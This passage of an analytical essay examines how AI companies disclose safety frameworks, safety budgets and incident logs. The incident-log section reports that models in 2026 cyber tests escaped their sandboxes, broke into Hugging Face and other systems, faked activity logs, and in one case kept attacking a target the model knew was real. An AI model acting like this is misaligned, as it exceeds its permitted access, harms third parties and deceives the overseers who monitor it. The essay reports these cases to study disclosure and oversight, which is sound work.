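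Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the wording "doesn’t look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the world in tests of autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. An earlier commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had also read a High cyber rating as probably triggering safeguards against misalignment. So the watchdog didn't invent its reading for this dispute, though the word "probably" somewhat supports OpenAI's claim that the text was unclear.

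The dispute has no known official outcome. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. OpenAI has publicly conceded only the ambiguity.

The framework still did some of what its supporters hoped. A small group with no inside access could use two public documents to make a specific accusation, and OpenAI had to answer it specifically. This would not have been possible if the company had published no framework. But OpenAI interpreted its own rule, in the same document that announced the release. Open weights would have let outside testers measure how long the model worked on its own, which would have helped with part of the argument but not with deciding what OpenAI's rule meant.

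### Comply or explain

British corporate governance has relied on optional rules that can be rewritten for much longer. A code recommends good practice, such as having different people as chairman and chief executive. A listed company may ignore any recommendation, but it must disclose that it has done so and explain why. Investors are then supposed to judge the explanation.

*Corporate Governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010) examined how 245 large non-financial companies used this freedom between 1998 and 2004. More of them complied over time. Those that didn't comply often gave standard explanations with little information about their own circumstances, and some gave no explanation. In a typical poor explanation, the board would state only that it considers its present arrangements appropriate.

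In *One Size Does Not Fit All, After All*, Arcot and Bruno found that companies that departed from the code for genuine reasons of their own performed better than the rest, including companies that simply complied. This supports flexible rules. It also means that somebody has to read the companies' explanations, because readers who only count departures will often mark down the wrong companies.

Anthropic's policy works similarly. The company promises to keep to the safeguards described in its risk report or report any departures from them. The British evidence suggests that such explanations will tend to become routine unless somebody penalises bad ones. British shareholders could at least vote against the directors, but Anthropic's ordinary shareholders have almost no say, and most people who would suffer from a dangerous model own no shares.

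### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI provided the best evidence so far that a published trigger can affect what a company does. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes that level as meaning, among other things, that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI had reached its conclusion about Astra the night before. It paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules.

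Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week halt to one kind of training for its latest models and said that its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in *Path to Astra* on 1 September and published the model's system card two days later.

A delay of this kind costs a company money and gives rivals time, so it is much better evidence than a promise to delay. It is unclear how much the framework contributed to the decision, because OpenAI also cited a recent incident in which its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and concluded that it needed an approach that went beyond the framework. Commentary on the 2025 version had already pointed out that OpenAI left its response to a Critical rating largely unspecified. A reader of the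 framework in July would have expected OpenAI to do something about Astra but couldn't have predicted what.

The same month, a dispute arose over who was carrying out the procedure. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed this and said that the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The published framework could not settle the dispute, because a company can reorganise the staff who do the work without changing the rules.

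### What a rewritable rule is worth

A published procedure is good evidence of what a company was willing to promise at the time, but much weaker evidence of what it will do when keeping the promise would hurt it. In the earlier arithmetic, the text of a rule is close to the easy statement that most unreliable companies could also make. Each time the company publicly keeps the rule to its own disadvantage, the evidence becomes more like the dated records of delay. OpenAI's pause in August is probably the clearest example from any frontier company.

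Published decision procedures are most useful as a standard to compare a company's conduct with. Compliance is fairly easy to check for plain duties, such as publishing a report every six months, and hard to check where the trigger is a matter of opinion. The procedures are evidence that a company has thought about when to stop, which no one could learn from model weights. They are not evidence that a model is safe, and they are only modest evidence that the company would hold back a dangerous one.

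A published procedure constrains a company less if the company can change it quickly. Anthropic has to publish a new version of its policy no later than the day it takes effect, so it could in principle weaken a rule and release a model under the new version on the same day. Its board would have to approve the change, but the trust has only a right to be consulted, and one of the trust's board seats was empty when version 3.4 took effect in July. It would help if a weaker rule applied only to models whose training began after the company had published it. The company could still correct its mistakes, but it couldn't rewrite a rule to let through a model it had already built.

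## Safety budgets

A company can follow its published procedures and still give the people who carry them out too few resources. A safety lead who must approve every release won't learn much about a model if only two people are testing it and they have no spare chips. Disclosing the company's safety budget, in money, staff or computing power, would give outsiders some idea whether it could keep its promises.

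The percentage a company reports spending on safety depends on what it counted as safety work and what total it divided by, so budgets may be no easier to compare than directors or rules.

### What a company can count

Money is the most familiar measure, but much of a frontier AI company's spending serves several purposes. If an engineer builds testing tools that both safety researchers and product teams use, someone has to decide how much of her salary counts as safety spending.

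Staff are easier to count. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems smarter than people, had about 25 members when the company disbanded it in May 2024, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). That was roughly 3% of the 770 or so people OpenAI had employed six months earlier. Other teams also did safety work, so the true share was higher. A headcount also doesn't show whether those people had the chips they needed for their experiments.

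Companies measure computing power in hours of specialised chip use. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic has called computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. But it is a poor measure of safety work that needs few chips, such as reading conversations or planning how to respond to a theft.

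Whichever measure a company picks, it still has to decide which work counts as safety. Safety researchers helped develop training on human feedback, which also made chatbots much more useful and so easier to sell. A company could reasonably call that work safety research, product development or both. Filters that block requests for help with weapons raise a similar problem, because they protect the public but are also a running cost of the product.

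### One company, four true figures

A hypothetical company uses 300 units of computing power, 100 for research and 200 for running its models for customers. Safety research uses 6 of the research units, and filters and other product safeguards use 6 of the customer units.

| What the company counts as safety | Divided by research computing (100 units) | Divided by all computing (300 units) |
|---|---|---|
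| Safety research (6 units) | 6% | 2% |
| Safety research and product safeguards (12 units) | 12% | 4% |

The company could truthfully publish any of these figures, though the largest is six times the smallest. The 12% is the hardest to defend because its numerator includes safeguards that run on the customer side, while its denominator includes only research computing. Someone who saw only "12% for safety" in a headline couldn't tell that the two didn't match.

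The choice also affects how a figure changes over time. Suppose the company's research computing triples next year to 300 units, and the part used for safety research doubles to 12. The company could accurately say it had doubled its computing for safety research, even though safety's share of research computing had fallen by a third, from 6% to 4%, as a critic could point out.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

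When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the team's work 20% of "the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", where "compute" means computing power. Few AI companies had put a number on a safety promise before, and this number was large.

The team lasted less than a year. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn it never received anything close to 20%. It got its computing power from OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips in between. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, complained of the same shortage when he resigned. Most of the sources thought the shortage grew worse after the board's failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman, which deprived the team of its most influential advocate, Ilya Sutskever. One thought the shortage had existed from the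 start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

One source also said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%, and gave three possible readings. To compare them, suppose that in July 2023 OpenAI had secured enough chips to supply 100 units of computing power a year.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
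| 20% spread evenly over four years | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 20% in total, mostly at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

If the team received 1 unit in its first year, OpenAI badly broke the pledge under the first reading, fell well short under the second and was exactly on schedule under the third. Under the third reading, nobody could show a breach before July 2027.

All three readings take 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, though many people understood the pledge as 20% of whatever the company had at any given time. If OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold over the four years, 20% of the July 2023 amount would be only 2% of the total by the end.

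In the summer of 2024, a group of senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. OpenAI replied that it was doing so over several years, and that the pledge "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company". Critics called this a rewriting of history, because they had understood that the computing power was for the Superalignment team.

The original announcement partly supports each side. It introduced the new team and the 20% together, which is presumably why so many people connected them. It also said that OpenAI expected many teams to contribute, so the company has a fair point that the pledge was never for one team alone. But the announcement dedicated the computing power to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. OpenAI's letter used the phrase "AI safety", which covers much more. For example, a filter that stops today's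 ChatGPT from insulting people would count as AI safety but hardly as work on aligning superintelligence.

A later press estimate put the team's actual share at 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power, but this doesn't settle the argument. If the company's total had tripled since July 2023, 1–2% would be 3 to 6 units in the example above, which might or might not meet the second reading's 5 units a year. If the total hadn't grown, the team would have had at most 2 units.

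Outsiders would have needed four facts that OpenAI never published:

- how much computing power it had secured by July 2023, and whether that included chips it had ordered but not yet received
- how much of the 20% was due in each year
- which projects counted
- how much those projects had used so far

The sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or their shares, but their accounts largely agree. The team probably got far less than an ordinary reader of the announcement would have expected. Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on definitions that only OpenAI could supply. It did not explain which teams the pledge covered until a year later, when it was already under criticism. It could have prevented most of the dispute by promising at least 5 units a year to named projects and publishing the amount every July.

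### Anthropic's week in July

Three years later, on 17 September 2026, Anthropic published measurements rather than a pledge. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. It appeared days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading companies to coordinate a slowdown.

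Safety work took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). In the invented company's table, the closest figure is the top left one, safety research divided by research computing.

凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), in Chinese, gives the fullest news account of the method. Anthropic's count of safety research excluded the computing power that runs its safety classifiers, which are filters for dangerous requests, and any work that improves both safety and capability. Both exclusions lower the figure, so Anthropic called it conservative. The company also said that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, so the share doesn't measure its whole safety effort.

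Anthropic also gave a figure of 12%. 凤凰网 describes this as safety's share of the research that AI itself carried out. EconoTimes describes it as the share of research computing that went to AI-driven research, which would not measure safety work at all. The first description is probably right, but the disagreement is a bad sign for budget disclosures, because both news outlets were reporting the same announcement and took the 12% as a share of different totals.

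A single week may also be unrepresentative for a company that trains models in large bursts. Suppose safety researchers use a steady 6 units of computing a week. Their share is 6% in an ordinary week with 100 units of research computing, 4% when a big training run raises the total to 150, and 10% in a quiet week of 60. Nothing suggests that Anthropic picked a flattering week, but a company could easily do so. Publishing weekly figures for a whole year would remove that option.

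Comparing Anthropic's 6% with OpenAI's 20% is meaningless, because the first is a measured share of a week's research computing in 2026 and the second is a promised share of all the computing OpenAI had secured by 2023. People will still make the comparison, and Anthropic will look worse. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing a number that was likely to disappoint people, and for counting in a way that made it smaller. It called its measurements prototypes and acknowledged that comparing companies would require common methods and independent checks.

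Outsiders have tried to estimate safety's share of research without help from the companies. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, an online analysis of what the companies publish, found a clear downward trend in that share at Anthropic. The trend may only mean, it noted, that the people who build products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, have started publishing more. Published work is a weak guide to a budget in any case, since companies choose which research to release.

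### What company accounts reveal

American accounting rules have required companies to report their research and development spending since the 1970s. This is probably the closest equivalent to a rule that companies disclose their safety budgets, though they still have a good deal of discretion over how they report the spending.

*Missing R&D* (Koh and Reeb, 2015) checked patent records for companies that left R&D spending blank in their accounts. It found that 10.5% of them had obtained patents, 14 times the rate among companies that reported spending of exactly zero. Researchers often treat a blank as zero because they assume the company did no research, so they overlook some companies that were inventing things.

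When Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, collapsed in 2002, its clients had to find new auditors. Koh and Reeb used this forced change as a second test. They compared these clients with other companies before and after the change and found further evidence that companies had some choice in whether to report research spending.

Most companies that left their research spending blank had no patents, and many presumably did little or no research. Research spending has had an accounting definition for half a century, and auditors check the figures. But AI safety spending has no agreed definition, and accounting rules don't require companies to report it separately. Alphabet, for example, reports a single research figure that covers Google's search engine, phones and driverless cars as well as AI.

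A prospectus would be a good place to disclose a safety budget because investors can sue over false statements in it. The public cannot read OpenAI's draft prospectus, which the company filed confidentially (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). In September, OpenAI ruled out a listing in 2026 (The National, *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks*, 2026).

Mowshowitz read Anthropic's public prospectus closely and thought that Anthropic was "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety" to sound like a normal company. That suggests investors may not push companies to publish safety budgets, because some shareholders would see a large budget as lost profit. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so 1% of that would be about $8 billion.

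### Audited disclosures of computing power

In November 2026, members of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts how AI will develop, proposed that companies regularly report how they use their computing power and let outside auditors check the reports. The main aim is to verify a slowdown, by showing how much computing power goes into making models more capable. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out four steps:

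1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips, with the chip-hours used, the person or account responsible, and details such as the code and data.
2. It converts different kinds of chip to a common unit, sorts the jobs into categories using both AI and human reviewers, and estimates how much capacity sat idle.
3. It publishes the results, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, any unresolved discrepancies and an estimated error rate.
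4. An independent auditor verifies the report.

Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that an auditor must check both that the computing power they can see matches the published split and that the company isn't using more somewhere else. The second check matters for safety budgets too. If a company reports 6 units of safety research out of 100 but has another 100 units of unreported research computing, the true share is 3%.

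Dean and Larsen illustrate the published report with an invented company that devotes 64% of its computing power to research on more capable models and 4% to other research. Another 19% serves customers, 4% runs safeguards and 7% is idle. The last 2% also serves customers, but the company uses the results to train its models. "Other research" is 4% of the total and about 6% of research computing. Adding the safeguards brings it to 8% of the total. Because the report includes every category, readers can work out all these shares, which removes most of the denominator problem.

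Deciding what counts as safety remains a problem. Dean and Larsen count anything that makes models more capable as capabilities work, even if it also makes them safer, but they admit that a crisp definition is hard to give. Westover and Sheffield (2026) take a similar approach in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* They would rather label harmless work as capabilities than let capabilities work escape the label. That is sensible for enforcing a slowdown, because a company couldn't avoid the limit by renaming its projects. But the remaining category is not a safety budget, because it leaves out safety research with commercial uses and can include narrow product work unrelated to safety.

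Under the proposal, the company would help with this by describing a random sample of perhaps 30 projects from the leftover category, with projects that used more computing power more likely to be chosen. If 10 of the 30 descriptions were of ordinary product work, readers could estimate that about a third of the category's computing power had not gone to safety. Because the sample is small, the true figure could be anywhere from a sixth to a half, but several reports would narrow that range.

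Dean and Larsen estimate that thorough auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to mislead the auditors. They don't think the basic version of their method is robust enough to verify a slowdown. If the 6% is a share of all the company's computing power, it is tolerable for checking whether capabilities research takes 64% or 20%. But it is far too large for checking a safety budget, since the whole "other research" category in their example is only 4%. A company that reported 4% but spent almost nothing might still pass the audit.

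The estimate is also untested. In their blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Larsen and Dean say they are "not very confident in any given detail". They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent.

Dean and Larsen also want the reports to carry legal risk. They suggest that companies first include the reports in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later in their financial disclosures. They expect that chief executives and boards would then check the figures carefully to be sure the company wasn't lying. This seems plausible, and the legal risk might do as much good as the outside audit. Anthropic has separately said it will give outside evaluators enough access to monitor its measurements.

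### Effort and results

Even a perfectly audited safety budget would measure a company's effort, which may not make its models safer. One company could use 10% of its research computing on safety tests and ignore the results, while another used 3% and found a serious flaw in time to fix it. A company's share might also fall as its models became safer, if it found a way to test them with less computing.

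Safety work may also be short of human reviewers rather than computing power. Anthropic disclosed in September that one of its monitoring systems flags about 100,000 records of AI agents' work each week for further checks, and that about 50 of the most serious go to human reviewers. If 50 is too few, doubling the system's computing power would only produce more flags than the same reviewers could handle, so outsiders would learn more from the number of reviewers than from the amount of computing power.

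The usual reply is that keeping up a safety share for years, even just for show, would at least slow a company down. As a rough calculation, suppose that a company's research computing doubles every year, and that its progress depends only on how much of this goes into making models more capable. Giving 6% to safety would put the company about a month behind where it could have been. Giving 20% would put it almost four months behind, longer than the 93 days by which Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the closed models in December. The actual delay is probably shorter, since some safety research also makes models more useful.

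A month's delay is a real setback, but one a company can bear. To be a credible signal by Spence's standard, it has to hurt unreliable companies more than reliable ones. It probably does, because a company that cares about safety wants the research anyway, while a careless one gets only good publicity in return. This works only if the company can't keep up the share it reports for safety by relabelling other work. One week's figure under the company's own definitions is therefore weak evidence that its leaders take safety work seriously, but two years of audited figures under fixed definitions would be fairly good evidence. Outsiders couldn't get this evidence from the model's weights, though they would still need other information to judge whether the model is safe.

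Companies could also publish how much computing power their safety teams asked for and how much they received. The most damaging part of Kahn's report was that executives kept turning down the Superalignment team's requests, which readers could understand without knowing what 20% meant. An allocation of 6% might be plenty if a company's safety teams asked for no more, but if they asked for 15%, readers would want to know who refused them and why. Managers could press their teams to ask for less, so the figures would be more believable if the teams could state publicly that they had needed more.

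## Incident logs

An incident log records what goes wrong, which can happen even when a company spends generously on safety. It is probably the most awkward of the five records to publish because every entry is an admission of failure. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each had to decide how much to disclose after their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests.

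### What belongs in a log

An incident is an event in which a model or a safeguard fails and harm follows, such as a leak of customers' data. A near miss is a failure that could have done harm but didn't, either through luck or because someone caught it in time. A known flaw is a weakness that staff have found but that hasn't yet contributed to any event.

The imaginary company's faulty update switched off its biology filter for 3 hours 20 minutes. This was an incident if a customer got dangerous advice in that time, and a near miss if nobody asked for any. If an engineer had noticed a week earlier that an update could switch off the filter, that was a known flaw, and the company should explain why nobody fixed it.

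A company that logs only incidents will have a short log and learn little from it, since near misses often have the same causes and are usually more common. Outsiders can't make up for this with their own logs. The OECD runs a public monitor that sorts AI events into incidents and hazards, but it relies on news coverage. Its entry on Meta's case, *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026), has an AI-generated summary of what the press had already reported.

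A useful entry has six parts:

| Part | What it should include |
|---|---|
| Date | When the failure began, when someone noticed it and when it ended |
| Model | Which model was involved and whether the public could use it |
| What happened | Which safeguard failed and what the model did |
| Discovery | Who noticed first: the company's monitoring, an employee, a customer, a victim or a journalist |
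| Harm | Who suffered, how badly, and how the company looked for harm |
| Remedy | What the company changed, and when |

An incident log can easily understate harm. In the imaginary company's entry, staff read 2,000 of the 41,000 affected conversations and found two of concern. If they chose the 2,000 at random, the best estimate is about 41 conversations of concern in all, and the true number could be anywhere from about 5 to 150. If they read the most suspicious conversations first, the two they found might be nearly all of them. The company needs to state in the entry how staff chose which conversations to read.

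The most informative part of an incident log may be who first noticed each failure, because that suggests how much else the company has missed. Ten failures that the company's own monitoring caught are more reassuring than three that the people harmed had to report.

### Why a short log can be a bad sign

Suppose one company has 20 incidents in a year and detects 90% of them, so it logs 18. Another has 60 and detects 20%, so it logs 12. Someone who compares only the logs would think the second company is safer, though it has three times as many incidents and doesn't know about 48 of them.

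A single company's log can mislead in the same way over time. If the careless company cuts its incidents from 60 to 30 and raises its detection rate to 80%, its log will double from 12 entries to 24. Its managers would then have to explain to journalists that the log grew because detection improved.

Readers of an incident log need to know the detection rate, the share of failures that the company's monitoring catches. This is hard to measure because a company can't count the failures it missed. It can estimate the rate by secretly staging failures, much as many firms send their own staff fake scam emails. If the company stages 50 failures and its monitoring catches 10, the detection rate is about 20%.

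Another way to estimate the total number of incidents is to have two teams search the same records separately. Suppose the first team finds 12 incidents, the second finds 20, and four are on both lists. The first team found four of the second team's 20, or 20%, so its own 12 are probably about 20% of the total, which would be about 60. Ecologists use similar reasoning to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate is too low if both teams tend to miss the same kinds of incident, as they might if they search with the same AI model.

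A log should also report how many conversations or test runs it covers, because a company with 500 million users will probably have more incidents than one with 5 million, even if the larger company is more careful.

### Whether publishing failures changes conduct

The best evidence that disclosing incidents reduces them comes from older industries. In 1996 Congress required American water suppliers to give their customers an annual report on contaminants and any breaches of drinking-water rules. Larger suppliers had to mail the report to customers, while smaller ones could publicise it in other ways. In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, Bennear and Olmstead (2008) studied 517 Massachusetts suppliers from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that the mailing requirement reduced the larger suppliers' total violations by 30–44% and their more serious health violations by 40–57%.

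Few households can switch to another water company, so lost sales are unlikely to explain this. Embarrassment and political pressure are better guesses.

Since 2010, American law has required mine owners that report to the financial regulator to include their safety records in their financial reports, even though the mine-safety regulator already published the same records online. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports*, compared these owners' mines with other mines before and after the change. Safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the other mines. Labour productivity also fell by about 0.9%, which suggests that the owners did something costly to make the mines safer. Repeating public records in a document that investors read was apparently enough to change how companies ran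 their mines.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants AI incidents reported in financial filings, as some are in Anthropic's prospectus. But the mines and water suppliers had less control over their records than an AI company has. Federal inspectors issue the mining citations, and water suppliers must test for particular contaminants on a set schedule, whereas an AI company can shorten its log by searching less thoroughly for incidents.

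Companies also tend to withhold the worst cases. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, compared cyberattacks that companies disclosed with attacks they withheld but outsiders later uncovered. Share values fell by about 0.7% in the month of discovery for the disclosed attacks and by about 3.6% for the withheld ones. Investors may have been partly punishing the secrecy, but Amir and colleagues concluded that managers were withholding the more severe attacks. They estimated that managers disclosed an attack only once investors already thought there was about a 40% chance that one had occurred. Their data exclude withheld attacks that nobody uncovered, so underreporting could be worse than they found.

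### How aviation gets people to report mistakes

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington flew into a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same ridge. The earlier crew's airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the crew that crashed.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System was set up in 1976 to spread such warnings. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send confidential reports to NASA rather than the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), because they would be reluctant to confess to an agency that can suspend their licences. NASA removes names and other identifying details before adding reports to a public database. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, unless it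 involves a crime or an accident.

The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. NASA warns against using them to measure how often a problem occurs, because reporting is voluntary and some kinds of event attract more reports than others.

AI companies could copy much of this, but anonymity would be difficult. There are many thousands of airline pilots, but only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, so rivals could often guess which one a report described. Confidential reports may make every company safer, but they do little to help outsiders judge a particular company, because they are designed to hide who made the mistake.

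Aviation uses both confidential and public reports. When an aircraft crashes, a separate government body investigates and publishes its findings, including the airline's name. A similar division might suit AI. Companies could report near misses confidentially to a body that can't punish them, and publish under their own names any incident that affects someone outside the company.

### The break-ins of 2026

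Several incidents of that kind became public within about two weeks in the summer of 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were testing how well their models could hack, in environments that should have had no connection to the outside world. The models found a connection and attacked real systems.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion by OpenAI's models before OpenAI did. It announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. On 20 July, after the two companies had compared evidence, OpenAI's staff linked the alert to Hugging Face's announcement.

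On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) published its first account. It wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", and credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the attack on its own systems. A week later, OpenAI added that the models had used exposed login details for four accounts on other services.

Two days from alert to announcement is quick, but OpenAI later published a technical report that described much earlier warnings:

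- **May:** The company's AI agents began leaving messages for one another in a shared internal system. By 26 May some had reached the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed some of this activity.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert about a hacking test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
- **5 July:** Staff responding to an outage found that the agents had taken over an internal system. They took it offline and blocked the weaknesses they knew about, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July.
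- **8 July:** Agents found another way out. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

OpenAI conceded that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It mentioned none of them in its first announcement, perhaps because it hadn't yet connected them. A log of near misses would have had at least three entries before anyone outside the company was harmed, and a reader who saw them together might have asked why the tests were still running.

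Even the fuller account has gaps. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI invited outside researchers to study the incident, but they looked only at 26 June to 13 July and agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated or fixed the problem. The site also cites a Reuters report that autonomous agents hijacked a German website in May, an earlier incident that OpenAI hadn't disclosed.

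Anthropic found its own cases only after OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it began searching its old test records on 23 July and stopped all hacking tests that day. By the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached hadn't noticed anything.

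Anthropic explained that its prompts had told the models they had no internet access, which was false because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside firm that runs such tests. The models mostly assumed the real systems were part of the exercise. Anthropic also disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real but had carried on. It left out the victims' names, most of the dates and nearly all the transcripts, though it promised to release one transcript with light redactions. Withholding the names is reasonable, because naming a company with weak security might attract more hackers, but it means that outsiders can't ask the victims whether Anthropic's account is right, whereas they could compare OpenAI's account with Hugging Face's.

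Meta disclosed far less. On 5 August, Mann reported in The Information's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, citing anonymous sources, that a model called Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed an incident and blamed an error by Irregular. SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026) noted that Meta's statement did not name the model. According to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Irregular called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had already disclosed.

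Delaware senator Blunt Rochester's letter to Mark Zuckerberg (2026) gives a good idea of what was missing. She asked when Meta had detected the activity, when it had told the victim, whether it had notified any federal agency, whether anyone had been watching the test, and whether any Meta model had done this before.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | Anthropic, after OpenAI's announcement | Not disclosed |
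| Who told the public first | Hugging Face | Anthropic | The Information |
| Time from the event to the company's account | 10 days from the start of the break-in, about 8 weeks from the first staff sighting of unauthorised internet access | 3 to 4 months from the earliest case, 6 days from its discovery | Unknown |
| Main omissions at first | The warnings in May, June and early July | Victims' names, most dates and most transcripts | The model, the victim, the date and how Meta found out |

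The timing broadly fits what Amir and colleagues found about cyberattacks. OpenAI published after its victim had done so, and Meta published after a journalist had the story. Anthropic's disclosure is the best evidence of candour of the three, because the victims hadn't noticed and the company could perhaps have kept quiet. But Anthropic was under some pressure, because OpenAI's announcement had led people to ask whether other companies had similar problems, and Irregular also knew about the cases.

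The episode also shows that a company's silence is weak evidence that it had no incidents. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, published soon after OpenAI's announcement, named Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI among the companies that had disclosed nothing similar, and warned that this didn't mean nothing had happened. Meta confirmed its own incident about two weeks later.

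Comparing the companies by number of incidents would be a mistake. Anthropic reported three incidents, but they involved six test runs, and a harmful file that one model put online ran on 15 outside systems. Any of these numbers could accurately appear in a log. On 22 July, Anthropic's log would have had no entries for these cases. Anthropic also reported that it had reviewed 141,006 runs, which means about one in 23,500 ended in a known break-in. OpenAI and Meta gave no comparable figure in their first statements.

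### What companies must report by law

None of the new AI laws clearly required a public report of these break-ins. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice all require companies to report some incidents to officials.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control, catastrophic harm, or some kinds of deception by a model | Similar to California's | Serious harm to people, property, the environment, critical infrastructure or basic rights, and serious security breaches |
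| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who receives it | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| What the public sees | An anonymised annual summary from 2027 | No individual reports under the public-records law | No report that the code requires anyone to publish |

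The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one involving death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. Breaking into a company and copying some of its data falls far below this threshold. A state official told a hearing on 10 August that OpenAI's incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

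The rule on deception is the only one that might have applied, because it doesn't require anyone to get hurt. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The rule excludes behaviour during a test designed to bring it out, and KQED took this to exclude OpenAI's hacking test. That reading is debatable, since the test measured hacking and not deception. But even if the exclusion doesn't apply, it would be hard to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

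A federal bill introduced on 23 July would require reports only of events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out. The bill was drafted before the news about Hugging Face. Excluding tests is sensible up to a point, because companies test models by trying to make them misbehave, and a law that treated every success as an emergency would discourage testing. The exclusion makes much less sense once a model has left the test and attacked a third party.

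California requires incident reports to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. IRMI, an insurance publisher, lists the same four items for New York. Neither list includes who discovered the problem, how long it went unnoticed or what the company did about it, so even a complete and honest report might not show officials whether the company monitors well or was lucky.

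New York's deadline is the shorter of the two, but its starting point matters as much as its length. According to Governor Hochul's memo on signing the original bill, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the deadline runs from when the company determines that a critical incident has occurred, so a company that is slow to decide gets more time. New York opened its portal for companies on 10 November 2026, and the reports will be exempt from its public-records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

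The European code comes closest to covering the summer's events, because it counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents and requires an initial report within five days. But it applies to models on the European market, and the model most responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal prototype, although GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was not.

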